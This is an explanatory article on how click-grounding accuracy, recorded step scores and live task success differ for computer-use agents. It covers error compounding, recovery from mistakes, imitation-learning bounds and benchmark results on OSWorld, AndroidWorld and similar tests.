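# Why single-step grounding accuracy can misrepresent how computer-use agents perform on long, multi-application tasks

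## What a click, a step and a whole task each measure

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software much as a person does, by viewing an image of the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. Some agents can also run code. Software makers do not have to build anything for the agent, so in principle one agent can handle any spreadsheet, mail program or website that a person can. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model fills out forms and moves through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Fortune (2026) reported.

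Researchers test these agents in two ways. In a recorded (or offline) evaluation, the model gets a stored screenshot that doesn't respond to its actions, and a scorer compares its answer with a stored correct one. In a live (or online) evaluation, the agent works in running software and the scorer checks the end result. Recorded tests cost little and show every model the same screens, so developers rely on them during training. The best scores on the easier recorded tests are now close to 100%. The same models often finish a much smaller share of whole tasks, though the gap sometimes closes. What each test counts as one success helps explain why.

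### The loop

A program called the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and some record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is over or reaches the harness's step limit.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by the MAI-UI team at Alibaba, describes an agent with a fairly typical list of actions. It can click or double-click at a pair of coordinates, drag, type, wait, run a command in a terminal, or ask the user a question. It can also end the task with a status of success or failure. Because stopping is an action the model has to choose, it can stop too early. Steps also vary in how much they contain. Over 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's replies on desktop tasks contain several actions, so ten of its steps can include more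 actions than ten of another agent's.

For each click, the model has to decide what to do and then find where on the screen to do it. Researchers call the second part grounding, which means turning a description of a screen element ("the Save button") into the point to act on. Some developers use separate models for the two jobs, a planner and a grounder. The website for *OSWorld*, a widely used desktop benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, describes a common arrangement in which a GPT model plans and a more specialised model locates the element.

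*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At each step, the computer is in a state that the agent can't fully see. The agent gets an observation, usually a screenshot, and picks an action based on the instruction, the current observation, and earlier observations and actions. That action moves the computer to its next state. The reward is typically 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, even if the task is nearly finished. Tests of clicks, steps and whole tasks differ in how much of this loop they run.

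### One small task, scored three ways

Suppose a user writes, "Export the March sheet of the budget workbook as a PDF and email it to Dana." A person might need a dozen actions to do this. They open the workbook, click the March tab, open the File menu, choose the export command and confirm a file name. Then they switch to the mail program, start a message, type the address, attach the file and send it.

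To measure **grounding accuracy**, a tester takes a single click from this sequence. The model gets a stored screenshot of the spreadsheet with the File menu already open and the instruction "click Export as PDF". An annotator has drawn a box around that menu entry, say from 40 to 260 pixels across and from 310 to 334 pixels down. If the model answers (150, 322), the point is inside the box and the item scores 1. If it answers (150, 340), the point is six pixels too low and the item scores 0. Grounding accuracy is the share of test items in which the predicted click falls inside the target element. A miss by six pixels and a miss by six hundred both score 0, although in running software the near miss might open the wrong dialog and the distant one might do nothing.

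To measure the **step success rate**, the tester cuts a recording of a person doing the whole task into steps. At each step, the model gets the user's goal, the recorded screenshot and the person's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. The step counts only if the action type, text and location all match what the person did. If the person opened the File menu and the model clicks the PDF button on the toolbar, the step scores 0, even though the button would have produced the same file sooner. For the next step, the tester still shows the model the recorded screen with the File menu open. Because every step starts from the recording, a bad action doesn't affect later steps.

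The **task success rate** needs a running computer. The agent gets only the instruction, and when it stops, a script checks whether the sent folder contains a message to Dana with a PDF of the March figures attached. Using the toolbar button is now acceptable, and so is a stray click that opens the print dialog, provided the agent notices and closes the dialog, which researchers call recovery. But even if the agent clicks the centre of every button, it fails if it exports the February figures because it never switched tabs, or if it leaves the finished message in the drafts folder.

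Grounding accuracy estimates how often an agent clicks the right target when someone else has chosen that target on the right screen. The step success rate estimates how often the agent's next action matches a demonstrator's, given that the demonstrator's earlier steps were all correct. Only the task success rate includes the effects of the agent's own earlier choices. Each action is another chance to go wrong, so a small error rate per click can become a large error rate for a task of a dozen actions.

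### Tests of a single click

ScreenSpot-V2 is a corrected edition of ScreenSpot, which had some wrong labels. It has about 1,270 items, with screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. The screenshots mostly show everyday screens with fairly large targets.

ScreenSpot-Pro is harder because professional programs crowd many small controls onto a high-resolution screen. Its 1,581 items come from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and three operating systems, according to Li and colleagues' *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025). The leaderboard's counts add up to 977 text targets and 604 icons. An icon has no label to match against the instruction, so the model has to recognise what the picture means. Li and colleagues weight every item equally, so accuracy on MATLAB, which has 93 items, affects the total score almost three times as much as accuracy on AutoCAD,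 which has 34.

OSWorld-G has 564 items on desktop screens like those in OSWorld, the live benchmark described below. It includes finer operations, such as putting the text cursor at an exact spot in a line. A variant, OSWorld-G-Refined, rewords the instructions to describe the element itself, so the model needs less knowledge of the program.

All three sets give the model an instruction that identifies one element by name or function, and a screen where that element is visible. The exception is a small group of OSWorld-G items in which the target doesn't exist and the correct response is to decline. In the budget example, a large part of the work would already be done, because somebody has decided that exporting comes next, opened the right menu and made sure the March sheet is in front.

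The tests also don't measure whether a model chooses the right kind of action. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out that a model can pick the correct point and still get the event wrong, such as by confusing a right-click with a left-click. They showed models from eight families two frames, from just before and just after a recorded action, and asked them to reconstruct the action. The best F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.96 on clicks but 0.76 on drags. When a model did recognise a drag, it usually located it accurately. These scores are not failure rates for agents, because recognising a past action is a different skill from choosing one, but they do show that a model can be able to locate an action without reliably identifying its type.

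A single screenshot also shows only part of the computer's state. Pillai and colleagues divide this state into what is visible, what the application keeps hidden (the clipboard, the current selection, unsaved changes), what is stored on disk, which programs are running or hung, and the context of the task. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. That difference doesn't matter when testing whether a model can locate the Save button, but it can determine whether an agent succeeds at a task that involves attaching the file to an email.

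### Tests of a recorded step

AndroidControl and Mind2Web are the standard collections of recorded steps. AndroidControl contains demonstrations in phone apps. Yang and colleagues count about 75,000 steps in its 14,000 demonstrations, or five or six steps in a typical one. Mind2Web contains demonstrations on saved copies of real websites. It has 2,350 tasks, and the version with screenshots that Yang and colleagues list has about 8,000 steps in about 1,000 demonstrations.

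AndroidControl has two levels of instruction, and scores on the two are not comparable. At the high level, the model gets only the user's goal. At the low level, it also gets a sentence describing the current step, such as "tap the share icon", which makes the task close to grounding. Yang and colleagues treat grounding as a special case of low-level tasks, meaning tasks that a single interaction completes. If an AndroidControl score is reported without its level, readers cannot tell whether the model had to plan.

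In Mind2Web, a step succeeds when the model selects the right page element and the right operation, including any text the operation needs. Researchers sometimes also report a whole-task score, which is the share of demonstrations in which every step matched. This score still compares the model's choices with a recording instead of carrying them out on a website, so one harmless detour makes the whole task count as a failure.

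Yang and colleagues call the underlying problem partial verifiability, in which several actions may be correct at a given moment but only one can be confirmed from the data. They found that this makes step scores weak predictors of live task success when developers train models by rewarding matches with the demonstrated action. The effect should be larger in software that offers more ways to proceed. A login page offers few, but in an online shop one can search, browse by category or follow a link from the front page, so a capable agent will often differ from the demonstrator without making a mistake.

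Supplying the history causes the opposite error. A model that would have made a mistake at step three still gets the correct screen at step four, so its score includes steps it would never have reached on its own.

### Live tasks

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer, 101 of which involve more than one application. Each task has a configuration file that sets up the machine's starting state, with particular documents in place and programs open. After the agent stops, the same file specifies which files and settings to fetch and which function should judge them. XLANG Lab wrote 134 of these functions. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some published scores cover 361 tasks.

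In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to "where my cursor is located" in a text document. Before the agent begins, a set-up script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer is still loading when the script presses the keys, the cursor ends up elsewhere and the agent starts with the task already broken. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes this and some 300 other reported problems, which a team of about ten people spent roughly two months repairing. Current scores refer to the repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025.

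Writing the final check is just as laborious. In one task, the user wants double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by a blank line. The checker has to accept the result whether or not the blank line's spacing changes too, because that depends on whether the agent selects both paragraphs at once or one after the other. OSWorld-Verified now gives some document comparisons a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Benchmarks of this type still make errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed runs from five of them and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong.

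AndroidWorld applies the same idea to phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android device. Each task is a template filled with fresh values. An agent asked to add a contact may get a different name and number on each run, so it cannot succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of taps. A script prepares the device before the task and afterwards reads the phone's files, databases and settings to check whether the contact is there.

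WebArena has 812 tasks generated from 241 templates. The agent works on websites that the tester hosts, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing code, so the pages do not change from week to week as public ones do. The scorer compares the agent's answer with a reference answer when the task is to find information, and inspects the site afterwards when the task is to change something, such as by posting a comment.

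OSWorld also includes tasks that can't be completed with the means provided, which an agent passes by declaring them infeasible. Most grounding tests, by contrast, guarantee that there is a correct place to click, so they don't specifically penalize a model that always clicks on something.

A live score measures the model and its harness together, and the step limit alone can change it substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to click a button doesn't depend on the step limit, but on the official OSWorld-Verified board, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces, it finished 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

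### What each kind of test leaves out

| | Single click: ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G | Recorded step: AndroidControl, Mind2Web | Live task: OSWorld, AndroidWorld, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | A description of the element and the right screen | The goal, a screen from the demonstration and the demonstrator's earlier actions | The goal and running software |
| Choosing the target | Left out | Tested against one accepted answer; left out with AndroidControl's low-level instructions | Tested |
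| Memory | Left out | Mostly left out, since the history comes ready-made | Tested when the task depends on earlier information |
| Recovery | Left out | Left out, since the model's errors have no effect on the next screen | Tested whenever the agent slips |
| Deciding when to stop | Left out | Tested only where the recording includes a final "finished" action | Tested |
| Tracing a failure to its cause | Easy | Fairly easy | Left out of the score |

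The last row shows the drawback of live tests, which is that their results are hard to diagnose. When an agent fails an OSWorld task, Pillai and colleagues note, the cause may be how the model read the screen, what the harness kept in memory, or a chance event in the environment. A pass is ambiguous too, because an agent can misread a screen and still succeed if no later step depends on it. Click tests therefore remain useful to developers who want to know what to fix, but problems arise when people use click scores to predict whether an agent will complete whole tasks.

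### Scores in the second half of 2026

Qwen-UI-Agent, from July 2026, is a convenient case because the MAI-UI team tested one model on almost everything.

| Test | What counts as a success | Qwen-UI-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | One click | 97.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, with zoom | One click | 81.5% |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | One click | 78.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | One desktop task | 79.5% |
| WebArena | One web task | 73.6% |

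On ScreenSpot-V2 the model misses about 32 of 1,270 items, so the set can hardly separate one strong model from another. The model scores 16 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro. That drop is nearly as large as the one from ScreenSpot-V2 to OSWorld-Verified, so the choice of screenshots can matter about as much as the choice between scoring clicks and scoring tasks. Tasks also vary widely in length. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long workflows with about 27 checkpoints each by Epoch AI's count, the same model fully completes 13.9%.

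Newer models do considerably better on ScreenSpot-Pro. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for Astra, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its models without tools. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 81.5% in a setting that let it zoom in on part of the screenshot before answering, which helps with tiny targets, so the figures do not form a single ranking.

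On 7 August 2026, according to Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified board, Claude Fable 5 led the models that work through the screen alone, with 86.0% in a run dated 1 August. Claude Opus 5 had 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can also act by writing code, had reached 90.2% on 25 July. Developers' own figures are close to these. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Fable 5 from Anthropic's documentation, and Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. With fewer than 370 tasks and a single run, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, so these scores don't show whether Fable 5 or Qwen3.8-Max is better. All of these systems score well above the 72.36% that people achieved in the original OSWorld study, where the best model completed 12.24% of tasks.

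Fable 5 scores about the same on individual clicks (87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro) as on whole tasks (86.0% on OSWorld-Verified). If every task took twelve clicks, and each had an independent 87.3% chance of hitting its target, all twelve would succeed only about one time in five. Fable 5 completes tasks far more often than that. OSWorld's ordinary office screens are probably easier to click accurately than the dense panels of professional software, many actions can be done with the keyboard, and an agent in live software can see that a click has missed and try again.

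## How errors on single steps add up over a long task

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Researchers call the drop in this chance as steps are added "error compounding", and it is severe over long tasks.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
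|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | about 1 in 12 million |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 73% |

The same formula gives the length of the longest task that an agent can finish with success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, raising p from 95% to 96% extends that length from between 13 and 14 steps to 17, while raising p from 98% to 99% extends it from 34 steps to 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow just when small gains start to matter most. A one-point difference between two models on ScreenSpot-V2, where Qwen-UI-Agent already scores 97.5%, could therefore mean a large difference in the length of task they can finish, provided that the misses on the test resemble the misses in real work.

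The per-step success rate p depends on both choosing the right action and carrying it out in the right place, so it isn't the same as grounding accuracy. An agent that chooses correctly 97% of the time and then clicks correctly 98% of the time has a p of about 95%, and it finishes 22% of 30-step tasks. Perfect grounding would raise that only to 40%, because the agent would still choose the wrong action on 3% of steps.

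Under this formula, Claude Fable 5 would need a p of 98.8% to finish 86% of twelve-step tasks, which is well above its click score on ScreenSpot-Pro. Part of the gap comes from the easier screens, and part comes from the formula's assumption that one wrong step ruins the task, which isn't true in most software.

### Errors that the agent repairs

Let e be the chance that a step goes wrong, and r the chance that the agent then notices and undoes the damage before the task ends. A step does lasting harm only if it goes wrong and the repair fails, which has probability e(1 − r). The chance of finishing is therefore

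(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the formula gives a completion rate of about 86% at 30 steps and 20% at 318. These values are illustrative and not fitted to any benchmark. An agent that errs on only 1% of steps but never repairs an error would finish about 74% of 30-step tasks and 4% of 318-step tasks. The agent with the higher error rate completes more tasks at both lengths because it repairs most of its errors, although a test of single steps would rank it second.

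Repairs use up steps. If each repair takes two extra actions, the sloppier agent needs about 29 more actions on the 318-step task, and a tight step limit can erase much of its advantage. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points on OSWorld-Verified when its limit rose from 15 steps to 100.

The formula's weakest part is its single value of r, since some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when no message prompted them. Ten configurations completed all three steps of a farming loop, but none went on to cook more than one basic type of meal. Similarly, in long building jobs with hundreds of gathering and hauling actions, an explicit progress counter seemed to keep agents on track,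 but they were liable to overlook small final steps that had no counter.

Office software has the same two kinds of error, visible and silent. If an agent exporting the March budget clicks the wrong menu entry, an unexpected dialog appears. If it exports the February sheet instead, the PDF looks normal. Suppose that 4% of steps go wrong visibly and the agent repairs 95% of those errors, while another 1% go wrong silently and it repairs none. It would finish about 70% of 30-step tasks, and silent errors would make up five-sixths of the unrepaired errors. Eliminating every visible error would raise success only to 74%. A missed click is usually easier to see than a wrong choice of data, so better grounding may mostly remove errors that the agent was already fixing.

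Agents also seem to have particular trouble with their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from TRAVERSE, a study of 2,518 agent runs in which many agents never recovered from their first error, and they seldom noticed what they had done wrong.

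It isn't clear that models with a higher p also have a higher r. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison of three models that tried to correct their answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which got 66% of answers right at first, corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model got 94% right at first and corrected 16.7% of its errors. One plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct. But a computer-use agent gets feedback from a new screenshot after each action, so these percentages can't be used as estimates of r.

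The harness can also raise r. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment during a run, so the agent can go back to an earlier point and continue with what it learned from the failed attempt. This improved task success over the baselines across several models and harnesses. It requires an environment that the harness can restore, so it can't undo an email that has already reached Dana.

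An error can also go unnoticed for many steps before it does damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run can return to clean with probability r, here a per-step probability, or fail permanently with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, half of all runs have failed by step 44 if the agent never repairs errors, by step 85 if r is 0.1, and by about step 270 if r is 0.5. A run that doesn't fail may still end contaminated, for example if the agent successfully sent a message with the wrong figures.

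### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula pⁿ also assumes that errors are independent. When they aren't, its estimate can be too high or too low. It is too low when errors cluster in a few hard tasks. For example, an agent that makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and gets half its steps wrong on the tenth has an average step accuracy of 95%, but it finishes about 90% of 30-step tasks, far more than the 21% in the table.

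When one error makes the next more likely, performance on long tasks can be worse than the average error rate suggests. In a classic result, Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound when an agent is trained to copy recorded demonstrations, because the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the agent's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

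*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains intuitively why the loss can grow with the square of the task length. If each step has an error probability of ε, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that cannot recover wastes that step and all later ones. With an ε of 1%, it wastes an average of 4.2 steps in a 30-step task and 15.2 in a 60-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could carry on normally after each mistake, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

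Which of these cases applies depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and this bound grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

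This better bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, which a recorded evaluation doesn't measure. To reduce this error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger. The agent acts, an expert supplies the correct action for every state it reached, and the next round of training uses the old and new examples together. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it interacts with the expert during training.

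The quadratic bound is a worst case, and it concerns cost per step rather than the chance of finishing the task. It also applies to pure imitation, whereas developers train many current agents partly by rewarding success. The bound still describes a real weakness of recorded tests, because an agent can perform very well on the demonstrator's screens but be unable to continue from the screen that follows its own first mistake.

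Language models can also become less accurate as a task goes on, since their earlier outputs become part of their later inputs. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the overall accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

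Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the input. Accuracy dropped further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. For models with over 200 billion parameters, a long correct history barely reduced accuracy, but errors in the history still lowered it.

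Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or that the models work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Thinking models could also complete many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which under the simple formula means getting about 99.99% of the additions right.

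So self-conditioning, at least in this form, is a poor explanation for failures of current reasoning agents. It may still persist in computer use because the screenshot after an error will contain that error. Sinha and colleagues could reduce the effect in non-thinking models by deleting the history, but deleting an agent's history doesn't close the wrong document or restore an overwritten cell.

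### What a recorded step score can guarantee

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects recorded step scores to success in live software:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

- J is the probability that the agent completes the task in live software within the horizon.
- H is the horizon, the maximum number of steps.
- M is the recorded score, meaning the probability that the agent picks the demonstrated action, averaged over the recorded states.
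- η (eta) is the probability that it picks some other valid action, averaged over the same states. A recorded test gives no credit for these.
- C measures the mismatch between recorded and visited states. For each state and each step, divide how often the agent is there by how often that state occurs in the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

The proof starts with recorded states, where the agent takes a valid action with probability M + η and an invalid one with probability 1 − M − η. In states the agent reaches by itself, the error rate is at most C times as high. Adding this maximum rate over H steps gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one invalid action. If every failed run contains an invalid action, the chance of failure can't exceed that limit either.

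If an agent picks a valid action 95% of the time on a 20-step task, and C is 1, its lowest possible value, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 20 × 0.05, which is zero. This bound is no use to a developer, because it allows both the 36% success rate that independent errors would give and the 90% that would result from repairing nine errors in ten. At 99% valid actions, the guaranteed rate rises to 80% if C is still 1, but it is 60% if C is 2 and zero if C is 5.

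Setting C to 1 is optimistic. Yang and colleagues treat the agent's history as part of the state, so the tenth step of a task is never in the same state as the first. In a collection of 20-step demonstrations, each step position accounts for only a twentieth of the recorded states, which makes C at least 20 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrators. With both H and C at 20, the error rate must be below 1 in 400 for the theorem to guarantee anything, so this threshold again shrinks with the square of the task length. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent can reach a state that never occurs in the recordings, such as a dialog opened by a stray click.

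A developer also can't determine η from a recorded test. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where one action matches the demonstration, another is equally valid and a third causes failure. One agent picks these actions with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it scores 20% on the recorded test but succeeds 90% of the time. A second agent, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, scores 40% but succeeds only 50% of the time. Training can raise M by shifting probability from other valid actions to the demonstrated one, which may not make the agent any better. If some of that probability goes to bad actions, the agent gets worse.

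Live software can violate the assumption that every failure contains an invalid step. A website may time out, a checker may reject a correct result, or the agent may run out of steps on a valid but slow route. Conversely, many runs succeed despite an invalid step. The theorem doesn't account for recovery from invalid steps, which is one reason its guarantee can be so far below an agent's actual success rate.

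The theorem is more useful for comparing versions of the same agent. If C and η stay roughly constant during training, a higher M raises the guaranteed minimum. Yang and colleagues show that a penalty for drifting from a reference model, such as one trained on the demonstrations, limits how much C and η can change. The theorem also helps explain why one click test predicts another so well. A click test has one step and usually one correct target, so H is 1, η is 0, and errors cannot accumulate.

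### Failure per minute of human work

Steps are an awkward unit of task length, because one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. Task length can instead be measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, uses that time to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts.

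Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results on research-engineering tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the same pⁿ formula, with minutes in place of steps. The model would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks, any one of which could end the attempt.

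If an agent's failure rate were constant, its horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its horizon for 50%. METR measured roughly a fifth in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizon.

An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under the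 half-life model.

The difference is much larger at high reliability. For that same agent, the horizon for 99% success is 52 seconds under the half-life model and about three seconds under the Weibull curve. METR's curve, a log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, although much useful work needs roughly that level of reliability.

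A falling failure rate is compatible with the evidence that one error makes others more likely. METR's data relate success to the lengths of different tasks and don't record when a run went wrong. The rate may fall because long tasks contain more routine work per hour, or because an agent can do some kinds of task at almost any length and others hardly at all, as in the example where errors clustered in one task out of ten. In either case, the risk within a single run could still jump after the first mistake.

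The time a task takes is also a poor measure of how many chances there are to fail. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the example of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81.7% for videos under two minutes to 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, because a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. Similarly, a slow download adds minutes to an office task without adding many decisions.

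That study compared models' horizons across nine benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, or very roughly two minutes as of March 2025. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but lagged by about two years.

The computer-use figure is a rough estimate. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length about as fast as on software tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It took human times from the lengths of the recorded demonstrations and adjusted them for the 28% of tasks that people failed. The figure is also out of date. The best models now finish about 86% of OSWorld-Verified, so two minutes can no longer be the task length at which they fail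 half the time, and the benchmark has too few failures left to estimate the new length well.

METR considered whether poor clicking caused the short horizons. OSWorld's developers had attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which would make grounding the main obstacle. But horizons were just as short on WebArena, where agents could read the page's underlying structure instead of having to find every target in an image. Poor clicking may have limited agents on the desktop in early 2025, but it doesn't readily explain why they did so badly on the web.

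## Phone agents: step accuracy on AndroidControl and task success on AndroidWorld

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of phone test directly by running 17 systems on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld under one protocol, with a limit of 20 steps for each live task. One of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks wouldn't start, which left 115. A task counted as a success only if the phone ended in the right state and the agent declared that it had finished.

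The table shows nine of the 17 systems. UGround is a separate grounding model, paired with a GPT model as the planner. The GUI-Libra models are Alibaba's Qwen models that Yang and colleagues trained further.

| System | Steps correct, given only the goal | Steps correct, given the action in words | AndroidWorld tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4% | 71.1% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 37.2% | 67.1% | 18.3% |
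| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 67.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8% | 77.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 82.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 78.4% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 85.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 86.2% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 88.9% | 42.6% |

Across the 17 systems, step accuracy in the goal-only column and task success on AndroidWorld have a positive correlation of 0.84. But systems with similar step scores can differ widely in task success. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-4o, GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4.1 all score between 56.5% and 57.5% on steps, a spread of four samples out of 398, yet they finish between 25.2% and 42.6% of tasks.

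Some pairs of models rank in opposite orders on step accuracy and task success. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats GLM-4.1V-9B by nine points on step accuracy, but it finished 9 live tasks while GLM finished 21. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. GPT-5-mini also scores lower than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on step accuracy and higher on task success, but there are so few samples that this reversal could be chance.

Breaking down the step scores helps explain the first reversal. When the models were told each action in words, GLM chose the right type of action on 89.2% of steps and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 78.6%. Qwen located the target more accurately, at 82.5% against 68.2%, but finished fewer tasks. Giving GLM a separate grounder, UGround, raised its AndroidWorld score only from 18.3% to 20.9%, a gain of three tasks, which suggests that poor tapping wasn't its main problem.

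### What the low-level instructions leave out

The middle column shows scores with AndroidControl's low-level instructions, and the column to its left shows scores with the high-level ones. Every system in the table scores 20 to 35 points higher with the low-level instructions.

That difference arises because a model given only the goal may choose a bad action, or may choose a good one that the demonstrator didn't take. A low-level instruction settles the choice in advance, which removes both possibilities and much of what separates good agents from poor ones. Across the 17 systems, the correlation between low-level step accuracy and AndroidWorld success falls to 0.66. GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-5 score almost the same on low-level steps, at 85.9% and 86.2%, but GPT-5 finishes almost twice as many AndroidWorld tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores four points higher than GLM on low-level steps but finishes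 4 tasks, compared with GLM's 21.

Extra training on clicks can make a model worse at choosing actions. Yang and colleagues added 20,000 grounding examples to the reinforcement-learning data for two of their models. ScreenSpot-Pro scores rose by about six and seven points, but low-level step accuracy fell by two to three points in both models. High-level accuracy rose by 1.5 points in the smaller model and fell by 3.9 in the larger.

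### Why agents finish more tasks than their step scores imply

If GPT-4o got each step right 57% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish 6% of five-step tasks and 0.4% of ten-step tasks. It actually finished 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, many of which take ten steps or more. Without recovery, an agent would need about 92% accuracy on each step to finish 42.6% of ten-step tasks.

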